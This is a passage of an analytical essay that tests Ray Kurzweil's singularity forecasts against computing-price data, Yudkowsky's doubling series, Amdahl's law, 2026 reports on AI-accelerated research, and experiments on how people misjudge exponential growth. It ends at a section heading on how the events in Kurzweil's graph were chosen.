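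All three estimates are about twice the formula's 11 months. They are also longer than the 14 months it gives for 2000, so the growth rate seems to have fallen when the formula predicts it should have risen. Kurzweil's later data show an 11,200-fold gain in computing per dollar between 2005 and 2023, while the formula predicts a gain of about 220,000-fold. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil describes his chart of computing per dollar since 1939 as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means ordinary exponential growth.

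The price of computation falls faster when the estimate includes each new low-precision number format. *To Store or To Regenerate?* puts this fall at about 41% a year, which means computation per dollar doubles every 16 months. This matches Kurzweil's recent figure, but designers can't keep cutting the number of bits per operation, because it cannot go below one. Hardware prices also leave out gains from software. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that advances in software and algorithms often bring large speed-ups on the same hardware. These gains support Kurzweil's broader case for accelerating progress, but his formula is about hardware.

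Spending has grown as Kurzweil's model requires. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, doubling every nine months. Cheaper computing accounts for less than half of those doublings, and most of the rest presumably came from buyers spending more on each machine. In the model, so much extra money should have made computing per dollar improve faster and faster, but the price data show no such acceleration.

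In 2026 some computing even became more expensive. *AI算力成本节节攀升* (Pan, 2026), a Chinese market report, cites data showing that rents for Nvidia's B200 chips had risen about 20% since the start of the year. *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that servers with Nvidia's AI chips will cost over 15% more from early 2027 because of memory prices. A shortage like this may pass without changing the long-term trend. But the formula doesn't allow for delays, and in about 2030 it would pass the ceiling on computing per dollar assumed in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation.

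### What a year of progress measures

Even if the formula were right about computing, it would not measure progress. By the formula, the computing that $1,000 buys grows by a factor of about 10^15 from 2000 to 2045, while the rate of progress grows by a factor of only 23 under Kurzweil's rule. In the first decade, computing per dollar grows about 450-fold and the rate of progress doubles. On his own figures, progress responds only weakly to cheaper computing. A graph of computing power can therefore look vertical in 2045 while technology as a whole advances at a speed people could still notice and describe.

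In *Singularity review repost*, the economist John Quiggin (2012) suggests that the response is weak partly because some problems, such as weather forecasting, require exponentially more computation for steady improvement. He also argues that progress outside computing has become very slow. A haircut takes as long as it did a century ago, and the average American spends more time driving on basic errands than people did a generation earlier. According to Quiggin, Kurzweil's supporters reply that future technology will make such limits irrelevant, since nobody will need a faster car once minds can travel as data.

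Quiggin argued that the economic effect of cheaper computing depends on how much more of it people buy as the price falls. If they buy only a little more, total spending on it shrinks, computers do much the same things almost for free, and the rest of the economy changes little. If they buy a lot more, digital methods take over one industry after another, and each begins to improve at the pace of computing. He judged the response of demand to price to be only slightly on the high side. The rush to build AI supercomputers since then suggests a stronger response, though new uses may have raised demand as much as lower prices did.

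Other measures of progress have problems too. *Measuring technological progress; a primer* (2005), a blog post on a University of New Mexico site, proposes measuring progress by the energy that an average person releases in a year through sources such as engines and electricity. This is better defined than Kurzweil's unit, but a more efficient engine would count as a step backward, and the post acknowledges that efficiency is also a form of progress.

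Kurzweil's unit depends on what counts as a paradigm shift. In one of the essays he reprinted in 2020, he measures a shift by how long a technology takes to come into wide use. The printing press took about a century, and mobile phones and the web took a few years. If a shift took four years in 2000, by his rule one would take about nine weeks in 2045 and a day and a half in 2100. Unenhanced people could hardly adopt a fundamentally new technology in a day and a half, and if they didn't, the shift would not count by this measure. To reach his figures for the end of the century, Kurzweil would have to count shifts that spread among machines or enhanced people, even if no one else adopts them.

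## The thought experiment of a thousand fast scientists

If the rate of progress doubles every decade, in 2045 it will be about 23 times the rate of 2000, which people could probably still follow. Kurzweil's best-known thought experiment leads to much higher rates. In *The Six Epochs* he imagines 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times more intelligent than today's scientists and thinking 1,000 times faster, because their brains are mostly nonbiological. One calendar year would be like a millennium for them. They would use it to increase their own intelligence and speed, and once both reached a million times today's level, "an hour would result in a century of progress".

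The arithmetic is right, since a million hours is about 114 years, but the figure depends only on speed. It would be the same with one scientist instead of a thousand, or with scientists no cleverer than today's. Kurzweil does not convert the extra intelligence into years, presumably because nobody knows how to.

A thousand scientists of ordinary ability who worked for 114 years would put in 114,000 person-years of research. The world's several million researchers put in that much within two weeks. To make a century of progress in a century of thinking, the fast scientists would have to be far more productive per hour than today's researchers, or there would have to be many more of them.

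### Subjective time

Subjective time is time measured by the amount of thinking done. A mind that runs a million times faster than a human one lives through a million subjective hours in each calendar hour. If someone took one second to answer its question, it would wait eleven and a half subjective days. A century of progress would still take it about a subjective century, so its research would look fast only to people who live on calendar time.

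The thought experiment fits Kurzweil's definition of the singularity much better than the doubling every decade does. A person who sleeps for eight hours misses about a week of progress at 23 times the 2000 rate, but nine centuries at a million times that rate. Someone who then spent a full day studying the results of one hour would fall another 27 centuries behind. Under the decade rule, progress would not reach that speed until about 2200.

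Kurzweil bases the factor of a million on hardware. He writes that a machine built like a human brain, but with 2004 circuits, would think at least a million times faster. Signals in a machine also travel at close to the speed of light, about three million times faster than in a brain.

To think fast, a computer needs enough components as well as fast ones. Kurzweil usually estimates that one brain performs 10^16 calculations per second. Running it a million times faster takes 10^22, and running a thousand such brains takes 10^25, not counting any computation for extra intelligence. That is about a tenth of the capacity he expected the world to add each year by the early 2030s, so on his figures the hardware would exist. But the same hardware could instead run a billion scientists at human speed. They would do as much thinking in total, but have to divide up the work, keep one another informed,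 and wait for others to finish any steps their own work depended on. Whether the hardware could produce faster minds, and not just more of them, depends on how well engineers can spread a single mind's thinking across many chips.

### Yudkowsky's series

Kurzweil expects the scientists to keep making themselves faster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, worked out where that could lead in his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*. (The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had made a similar argument in 1985.) Yudkowsky started from the rule that computing speed doubles every two years, which he took to mean two years of work by computer designers. If computers as capable as humans take over that work, the first doubling takes them two calendar years. They then think twice as fast, so the next two subjective years of work take one calendar year, and the two after that take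 six months. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on adds up to four years, by which time infinitely many doublings have taken place.

The same result follows if speed rises smoothly instead of in jumps. Let s be the researchers' speed relative to humans and τ the subjective time they have lived through, in years. Speed doubles every two subjective years, so s = 2^(τ/2). Subjective time passes at the rate dτ/dt = s, where t is calendar time. Combining the two equations gives

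ds/dt = 0.347 s², and therefore s = 2.89/(2.89 − t).

This growth is hyperbolic in calendar time, and speed becomes infinite after 2.89 years, a finite-time singularity. It happens sooner than four years because the researchers benefit from each small improvement at once instead of waiting for a full doubling. In their subjective time, the growth is exponential and never ends.

If Kurzweil's scientists needed the same amount of thinking for every doubling of their speed, they would reach infinite speed on a definite date. This conflicts with his insistence that growth rates stay finite. For his definition of the singularity to hold, something has to slow the acceleration, and the thought experiment doesn't include anything that would.

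Members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists, debated the series that November. The economist Robin Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, objected that computing power is not the same as smartness. Another member replied that once computers match human intelligence, greater speed is enough, which seems right, since the series requires only faster minds. Hanson also asked for a better argument that computing power doubles every two subjective years. This is harder to answer, because humans designed all the computers in the historical record, and for humans a subjective year is as long as a calendar year. Past doublings therefore cannot show whether a doubling takes two years of thinking or two calendar years.

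Eugene Leitl rejected the starting rule, arguing that computer hardware was already close to saturation. He was wrong about the price of computing, which kept falling for decades. But he also expected engineers to reach the limits of chip manufacturing and then have to wait for nanotechnology, and that wait would take calendar time.

### Work that runs on calendar time

Fast thinking does not make cells divide sooner or factories go up faster. Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup when some steps stay slow. If a fraction f of a job cannot go any faster and the rest goes s times faster, the whole job goes 1/(f + (1 − f)/s) times faster.

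If a research project takes 100 days, with 60 spent thinking and 40 on experiments, a millionfold increase in thinking speed cuts the 60 days to about five seconds. The experiments still take 40 days, so the project goes only 2.5 times faster. If experiments had taken one of the 100 days, it would go about 100 times faster. The scientists would get half of the millionfold gain only if experiments took no more than about nine seconds of the original 100 days.

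A delay in manufacturing also changes Yudkowsky's series. Suppose each doubling requires a new generation of chips that takes three months to make, however fast its designers think. The doublings then take 2.25 years, 1.25 years, 0.75 years and so on, approaching three months but never falling below it. The sum no longer converges, and growth approaches an ordinary exponential. After ten years the researchers would be almost 17 million times faster than humans, and they would wait about four million subjective years for their next chips. A fixed delay therefore produces something very close to the singularity Kurzweil describes, with growth that is finite at every date but far too fast for people to follow.

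Delays can also keep progress much slower than that. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in a 2024 essay also called *Machines of Loving Grace* that extra intelligence brings limited returns when other things are scarce. Experiments take time, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and human habits restrict what anyone can do. He expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. That is a tenfold speed-up, less than half of Kurzweil's 23-fold rate for 2045. But Amodei thought AI would find ways around many of these limits over time.

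Kurzweil's answer to the manufacturing problem is nanotechnology. In 2005 he predicted that machines working at the molecular scale would make almost any product from cheap raw materials and information in the 2020s. As of December 2026, no such machines exist. He also quotes Vinge's argument that humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can test possibilities in their heads, while evolution has to test each design in the world. Vinge expected much faster simulation to bring another leap of the same kind.

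Simulation works well where scientists already know the rules. An engineer can test a bridge in software, but nobody can simulate a patient's response to a new drug without first measuring a lot of biology. Amdahl's law treats f as fixed, but fast scientists would try to reduce it. They could plan experiments more carefully, run many at once and build faster instruments, so the 2.5-fold limit in the example is probably too low.

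Salamon (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, argued that the present pace of technology is a poor guide to the pace after machines become intelligent. She wrote that the world economy around 5000 BC took two centuries to grow by the amount it now grows every ninety minutes. That is a speed-up of more than a millionfold, even though human neurons got no faster. She took this to show only that slow innovation today does not guarantee slow innovation later, not that AI will speed things up again.

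Her example also counts against Kurzweil. People today live with a rate of output a million times higher than that of 5000 BC, and it does not look infinite to them. However, billions of them share the work of producing that output, while everyone except the fast scientists would only observe the scientists' progress.

### When each advance is harder than the last

Yudkowsky's series also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. Researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so later ones may take more thinking. The table shows the effect if the first doubling takes two years and each later doubling needs a fixed multiple of the thinking the previous one needed.

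| Thinking needed, compared with the previous doubling | Calendar years for the first four doublings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Infinite speed after 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | Infinite speed after 8 years |
| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Exponential growth |
| Three times as much | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | Growth slower than exponential |

The outcome depends on whether the difficulty of each doubling grows faster than the researchers' speed. If each doubling needs less than twice as much thinking as the last, it takes less calendar time, and the total time is finite. If it needs more than twice as much, progress slows even though the researchers keep thinking faster.

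Computer scientist Ed Felten, in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, wrote that he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity, and that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially. Yudkowsky's series does provide a theoretical basis, but only if the difficulty stays below this threshold. In a comment on the post, AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed Felten's claim about growth. Human population once grew by 0.001% a year, then by 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, and anything whose growth rate keeps rising is growing faster than exponentially. Christiano agreed that growth rates cannot rise forever, but wrote that if they rose very much further, most people would count that as a singularity, even though nothing had become infinite.

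### AI research in 2026

AI companies now use their own models to develop new ones, so their experience provides some evidence of how much research speeds up when thinking gets faster. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

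A twofold speed-up of progress requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates about tenfold, and compares it to a "time warp bubble" in which Anthropic's staff live through ten days for each day outside. Her calculation has three steps:

- Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times faster to double the overall pace.
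- Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up, which gives a factor of four to nine.
- Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the factor to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about 12.

Under Cotra's square rule, if Kurzweil's scientists thought a million times faster but had no more computing power for experiments, algorithms would improve only a thousand times faster. An hour would then produce roughly six weeks of progress instead of a century, even before accounting for new ideas becoming harder to find. Nobody knows whether the rule holds so far outside the range of the data. But AI research depends less on physical experiments than most sciences do, and even there the limit on experiments would remove most of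 the gain.

The limit may be looser than Amdahl's law implies, though. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, examines Anthropic's report that its contributors now merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. If tasks other than coding had taken half their time and nobody could cut back on them, faster coding could at most have doubled the amount of code. Staff seem to have changed how they work because code now takes less effort to write, although some of the extra code may be worth little, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his analysis. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the METR team saw no diminishing returns at Anthropic strong enough to prevent further acceleration. Cotra warns that if the speed-up feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence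 within a year.

OpenAI's figures show a sharper change. Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and their "loss" measures how badly they predict it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the company's loss figures and argued that they are key to understanding advances in AI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 models OpenAI had tested on the same sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

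AI may not be the cause. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research and spare computing power all at once. The change in loss may also overstate the change in ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indexes of overall capability show no matching break in trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did find strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of ability, and attributed it to reasoning models,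 which work through a problem before they answer.

A twofold or sevenfold speed-up is far too small to look infinite. Progress in mathematics comes closer, perhaps because it needs hardly any physical experiments and computers can check the proofs. On October 6, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. The next day, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. The results resolve some of the main open problems in his field. By November 8, when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, problems were being solved too fast for him to cover each one on his blog.

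Later that month, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof came with 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Reading the code at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about twenty months. On November 25, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson wrote that people might take years to understand the new solutions. The past week felt to him very much like the beginning of an AI singularity as he had always imagined it, though he hoped it would affect only hard mathematical problems. He had been less impressed by the idea in 2008, when his post *The Singularity Is Far* contrasted Kurzweil's steady march of progress with his own view of history as "a few fragile and improbable victories".

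If an expert cannot keep up with his own field, that is good evidence for the looser definition of the singularity, under which progress is too fast for people to follow. It is weaker evidence for progress that looks infinitely fast, since Aaronson could still count and date the results and explain what many of them proved. Some of the difficulty also came from poor writing rather than speed. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, found one of the October proofs unclear and full of unexplained references to earlier work.

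People can fix that, but it takes time. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson describes a paper on minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network using links with the lowest total weight. An AI model produced the main ideas, and the three human authors then checked, simplified and clarified them. As long as people have to do that work, part of the research will go at human speed.

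## Experiments on how people judge exponential growth

Aaronson fell behind his field because results arrived faster than he could read them. Kurzweil expects progress to surprise people for a different reason, which is that they intuitively view the future as linear. He thinks they do this because recent experience dominates their memory and because a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight. His evidence in *The Six Epochs* is mostly anecdotal. For instance, at a 2003 conference on the future of life, almost every speaker used the last fifty years as a model for the next fifty.

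Psychologists began testing claims like Kurzweil's long before he made his. If he is right, people who see the start of an exponentially growing series and have to continue it should guess too low, and their error should increase with the growth rate and with how far ahead they look. If people literally extend a straight line, they should also overestimate the drop in a series that shrinks exponentially, because such a series levels off above zero while a straight line keeps falling.

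### Wagenaar's experiments

The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the founding experiments in 1975. Participants saw five successive values of a growing series, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and had to extend it by intuition. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the correct value five steps after 148 is 22,026. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that in one of the experiments 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

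*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) describes the answers with an equation. When a series grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people extend it by a factor of αe^(βb), where β is the share of the growth rate that they take into account and α is their general willingness to name large numbers. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. The table applies these values to the series above, with α set to 1.

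| Way of extending 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 | Value five steps later |
|---|---|
| Correct exponential | 22,026 |
| Straight line through the last two values | 613 |
| Straight line through the first and last values | 329 |
| Equation for numbers (β = 0.20) | 402 |
| Equation for graphs (β = 0.04) | 181 |

Raising α to 1.1 would increase the last two figures by about 60%. Even then, the answers would be about as low as those of someone who drew a straight line.

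When participants extended a series one year at a time, they multiplied by the same factor at every step rather than adding a constant amount, but the factor was much too small. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, concluded that people use the correct rule with the wrong parameters.

Experiments with shrinking series confirm that people don't simply extend a straight line. In 1977 Timmers and Wagenaar gave 21 such series to 35 students at Utrecht, allowing 30 seconds for each. One was 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, where a straight line through the last two values falls below zero within a year. Students who had to predict a later value mostly answered too high, so they underestimated the decline, whereas a straight line would have overestimated it. They still did much better than with growing series.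 The median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the students were about right. Kurzweil's word "linear" therefore describes the size of the error for growing series well, but not how people arrive at it.

The 1978 study tested whether more data would improve people's estimates by giving 128 psychology students at Leiden three, five or seven values covering the same range. Students who saw three values gave answers about three times as high, and so more accurate, than those who saw seven. They were no more sensitive to the growth rate, since β was close to zero in every group, but the bigger jumps between values made them more willing to give a large number. If the same holds outside the laboratory, someone who reads about technology every day may expect less progress than someone who checks once every few years.

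Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study seriously flawed and warns researchers against carrying its errors forward, so its exact percentages deserve some caution. Other researchers have since found the same underestimation with different people and tasks, so the finding does not depend on those percentages.

### Savings and epidemics

Compound interest is exponential growth, so the same error affects household finance. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* quotes Stango and Zinman's definition of exponential growth bias as a tendency "to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively", which is close to Kurzweil's phrase. In the first experiment of *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected retirement savings to grow linearly over forty years. At 7% interest, $1,000 becomes about $15,000 in forty years,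 but someone who adds $70 in interest for each year expects $3,800. Kurzweil's rule for the pace of progress also implies growth of about 7% a year.

Lammers and colleagues (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans to estimate the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days, March 17 to 21. The average estimates rose almost in a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the whole period by 45.7%. This study fits Kurzweil's account better than most laboratory tasks do, because the participants were misjudging growth they had just lived through.

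A low forecast is a mistake only if the growth continues. Wagenaar and Timmers therefore told participants to assume that nothing would interrupt the trend. Ryan and Evers (2021) instead showed people graphs of real case counts for the United States, Singapore, Japan and Poland, and asked for forecasts up to ten days ahead. Someone who expected social distancing to slow the virus could reasonably forecast fewer cases than exponential growth would produce. Similarly, a person who doubts that computing power will keep doubling until 2045 may not be making a mistake. The experiments with a fixed trend show that people are bad at working out where it leads, but they give no reason to believe that any particular trend will last.

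### What reduces the error

*Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* reports that participants judged exponential growth with less bias when Lammers and his co-authors gave them intermediate arithmetic steps towards the final number of infections. These participants also supported social distancing more than those who did not receive this help.

In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) described growth to one group by its rate and to another by its doubling time. The group given doubling times showed a much smaller bias. Kurzweil usually gives doubling times, so his readers already see growth described in the way that is easier to judge.

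However, people also tend to underestimate the effect of slowing growth, and doubling times don't fully correct this error. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, participants estimated case numbers under fast and slow growth, and how many cases the slowdown would prevent. The last answer should equal the difference between the other two. Among participants asked about the slowdown first, between 66% and 76%, depending on the wording, gave a smaller number than their own estimates implied. This error could mislead people who accept Kurzweil's trends as easily as people who reject them. Computing power that doubles every year grows about a millionfold in twenty years, but if it doubles every two years, as recent chip prices suggest, it grows only about a thousandfold.

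Inverting a growing series so that it shrinks also works well. Timmers and Wagenaar suggested describing rising prices by the litres of petrol that a dollar buys, and Kurzweil's charts could likewise show the falling cost of a calculation. Asking for a date helped further. When students estimated when a shrinking series would reach a certain level, even the weaker answers, at the third quartile, were 1980 to 1982, and the right answer was 1980. Inversion helped less with graphs. Another 27 students compared 72 pairs of curves, one rising and one falling, that would reach the edge of the graph at the same moment. In 67% of the comparisons, they expected the curve that started steeply and flattened out to get there before the one that started slowly and steepened. Which of the two was rising made hardly any difference.

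Experiments on logarithmic graphs, which turn exponential growth into a straight line, have given mixed results. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (2022), Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene tested 521 people, who extended straight trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones when the data were noisy. A logarithmic scale and mathematical knowledge both reduced the error. In Hutzler and colleagues' *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), 122 participants underestimated an epidemic's growth most when the scale was linear and the epidemic was well advanced, and were more accurate with a logarithmic scale. But Romano and colleagues found in 2020 that people had much more trouble describing a logarithmic graph and making predictions from it than a linear one.

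Part of the disagreement may come from giving people different tasks. In *Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy et al., 2023), people given a linear graph answered about 90% of the first three questions, which asked them to describe the graph, correctly. About 40% of them then answered incorrectly when asked to compare curves and predict their growth. The logarithmic scale helped with that prediction but made the graph harder to read, because people treated the small marks between the labelled values as evenly spaced. On a further question, people underestimated growth with the linear scale and overestimated it with the logarithmic one. Kurzweil plots many of his trends on logarithmic scales, so his charts may stop some readers from expecting linear progress but lead others to expect too much.

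All these remedies depend on people knowing they need help. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, offered participants arithmetic assistance for a price. The amount participants would pay was hardly related to how much the assistance would have helped them. According to *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, people with advanced training in mathematics also make the error. Kurzweil is therefore right that the habit is common, even among sophisticated people, though they could correct it in a few seconds with a calculator.

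### Misjudging a curve and being unable to follow events

Arithmetic can correct a person's misjudgment of an exponential curve, but it can't help people keep up with events that happen faster than they can take them in. For example, the Lean code for the Riemann proof would take twenty months to read, and calculating that figure doesn't let anyone read it faster.

The experiments support only the claim that people misjudge exponential curves. Participants typically had 20 or 30 seconds to produce a single number, and none of them had to understand a stream of new inventions. The remedies that worked were arithmetic or restating the same figures. Neither made the participants' brains faster, so the speed of the brain cannot have been the main cause of the error.

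The bias also gives no reason to expect anything special in 2045. A technology that doubles every year grows 32-fold in five years. With β at 0.20 and α at 1, a typical person expects it only to double, and so underestimates it by a factor of 16. This factor is the same whether the five years begin in 1985 or 2045, because it depends on the growth rate, not the level. Timmers and Wagenaar found that the size of the starting numbers had no systematic effect, at least for shrinking series. If progress doubles only every decade, it grows by 41% in five years where people expect 7%, so the result is about a third higher than they predicted. On a double exponential curve the errors would grow over time, but each would still be finite, and people could have calculated it in advance.

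Kurzweil's favourite illustrations are about people misjudging exponential growth. In one, lily pads on a lake double every few days. The owner sees that they cover less than 1% of the water and leaves for a few weeks. When he returns, they cover the whole lake and his fish are dead. He could have predicted this before he left, since seven doublings take the pads from 1/128 of the lake to all of it. If he had stayed, he could have followed the growth easily, because the last doubling only takes the lake from half covered to fully covered. Wagenaar and Timmers ran three experiments on almost the same problem, with duckweed on a pond.

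Teichman and Zamir cite the biographical dictionary of Ibn Khallikan, a thirteenth-century scholar, for the chessboard story. In Kurzweil's version, the emperor of China promises the inventor of chess one grain of rice for the first square, two for the second, four for the third and so on. The total is 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 grains. The emperor agreed before adding them up. He could never have supplied that much rice, but he would have understood the total. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that computing had reached about the middle of the board, after slightly more than 32 doublings. The number of grains grows much faster on the second half of the board, but the doubling rule is as easy to follow there as on the first.

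Kurzweil makes the same point about a real technology, the early Internet. Sceptics in the mid-1980s saw only a few thousand new nodes a year. Doubling 20,000 nodes ten times would have given them about 20 million, roughly the size the network reached a decade later. He also mentions biochemists who had spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted in 1990 that the rest could be finished in fifteen years. If output doubles every year, sequencing the whole genome takes less than fourteen years.

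The Internet comes closest to showing a limit of capacity, because nobody can read everything online. But nobody could read everything in a large library in 1900 either, and Kurzweil counts the Internet's nodes, which nobody has to understand one by one. He argues that people will be unable to keep up because their neurons are slow, which limits what he calls the brain's "bandwidth" for new information. To test that argument, an experimenter would have to present new developments at a rising pace, give participants accurate forecasts of that pace, and record when they stopped understanding the developments.

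## The "Countdown to Singularity" graph

In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil uses a graph titled "Countdown to Singularity" as evidence that change has accelerated throughout the history of life, not just in computing. Each point stands for a major event, from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis gives the time from the event to the present, and the vertical axis gives the time from the event to the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal steps along them multiply the time by equal factors. The first complex cells came two billion years after the origin of life, while the World Wide Web came fourteen years after the personal computer. The points in between lie close to a straight line.

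Kurzweil writes that the line does not depend on his choice of events. To show this, he plots fifteen lists of events together, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points scatter more, but the trend looks the same. He also plots 28 "canonical milestones" that the physicist Theodore Modis distilled from thirteen lists. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis pooled 302 dates, sorted them into time intervals that get wider toward the past, and dated each milestone by the peak of a cluster.

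All three versions plot only dates. Kurzweil says they show order and complexity growing exponentially, but this requires a further assumption. Modis defines an event's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next event. If all milestones are equally important, those followed sooner by another milestone must have added more complexity. With Kurzweil's dates, the personal computer would then have added about 140 million times as much complexity as the origin of life.

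### What the straight line means

A straight line of slope 1 on these axes means that the wait for the next event is always the same fraction of the time left before some date T. Suppose the fraction is one half and T is today. If the first event happened four billion years ago, the next three happened two billion, one billion and 500 million years ago. The 33rd happened eleven months ago and the 42nd sixteen hours ago, and infinitely many more fit into those sixteen hours. The rate of events is 1 divided by the wait, or 2/(T − t), so it grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite at T.

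Exponential growth looks different. An exponential curve through the first and last points of Kurzweil's graph would halve the wait between major events every 148 million years. Major events would have been 19 years apart when the dinosaurs died out, and 14 years apart throughout the Stone Age. If the rate instead doubled every decade, major events three centuries before the personal computer would have been 15 billion years apart, which is longer than the age of the universe. Kurzweil does allow the doubling time to shrink, but it also shrinks on a hyperbola.

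The word "exponential" may come from counting events instead of years. In the example, each wait is half the previous one, so the rate doubles with every event and is exponential in the number of events. Modis fitted such an exponential to his milestones. On that curve, the next four milestones would come after waits of 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years, and all future milestones would occur within 26 years. People still alive in 2026 would have witnessed "all the change that can ever take place". He thought this absurd and preferred an S-curve, which also fitted slightly better.

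In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that the exponential predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 and that none appeared. He was judging his own forecast, and someone else might count smartphones or deep learning as milestones. But the predicted intervals between milestones after 2018 add up to less than three years, so every milestone the curve predicts should already have happened, whichever events are counted.

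### Drum's extension and Kurzweil's reply

Kevin Drum (2005), a blogger who agreed with Kurzweil about artificial intelligence, was the first person to extend the graph's line. In *The Singularity*, he complained that the graph "cheats" because it stops about thirty years before Kurzweil's book came out. He continued the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. In that case, he wrote, the singularity should have been imminent, not forty years away.

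The figure of a week depends on where Drum stopped extending the line. If he had continued it to one day before the present, it would have shown major inventions a few hours apart. The horizontal axis measures time back from the present, so a line of slope 1 always reaches a gap of zero between inventions at the present. Kevin Kelly reproduced Drum's chart in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, and wrote that the same graph drawn in 1800 would have pointed to a singularity in 1800.

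Kurzweil told Drum by email that nobody can validly extend a line on a plot with two logarithmic axes. In his 2006 reply to Kelly, he called the extension "utterly invalid" and wrote that a trend can be extended only when the time axis is linear and the other axis logarithmic, and even then only after checking that growth will not level off. For forecasts he pointed to a different chart, which shows how long technologies such as the telephone and television took to come into wide use. He told Kelly that the "Countdown" graphs were meant only to show that paradigm shifts had accelerated in the past.

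He is right that the graph cannot show the future. Zero has no logarithm, so the time axis cannot reach the present or go past it. The date at which the wait for the next event falls to zero also depends partly on the year from which time is measured back. Using 2045 instead of 2005 would hardly move any point older than a thousand years, but the line through those points would then lead to 2045.

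The reply is wrong as a general rule, though. Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun to the length of its year, is a straight line on two logarithmic axes, and astronomers can extend it to planets Kepler never saw. The line represents an equation, which gives the same predictions on any axes, though those predictions can fail if the equation stops applying.

The axes Kurzweil recommends don't support his claim either. The page after the original graph shows the same events with time on a linear scale and the waits between them on a logarithmic one. An exponential trend would be a straight line on these axes, but the points fall gently for billions of years and then plunge at the right-hand edge. Kurzweil says this version shows the acceleration "more dramatically", but it also shows that the acceleration was not exponential.

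### Who chooses the events

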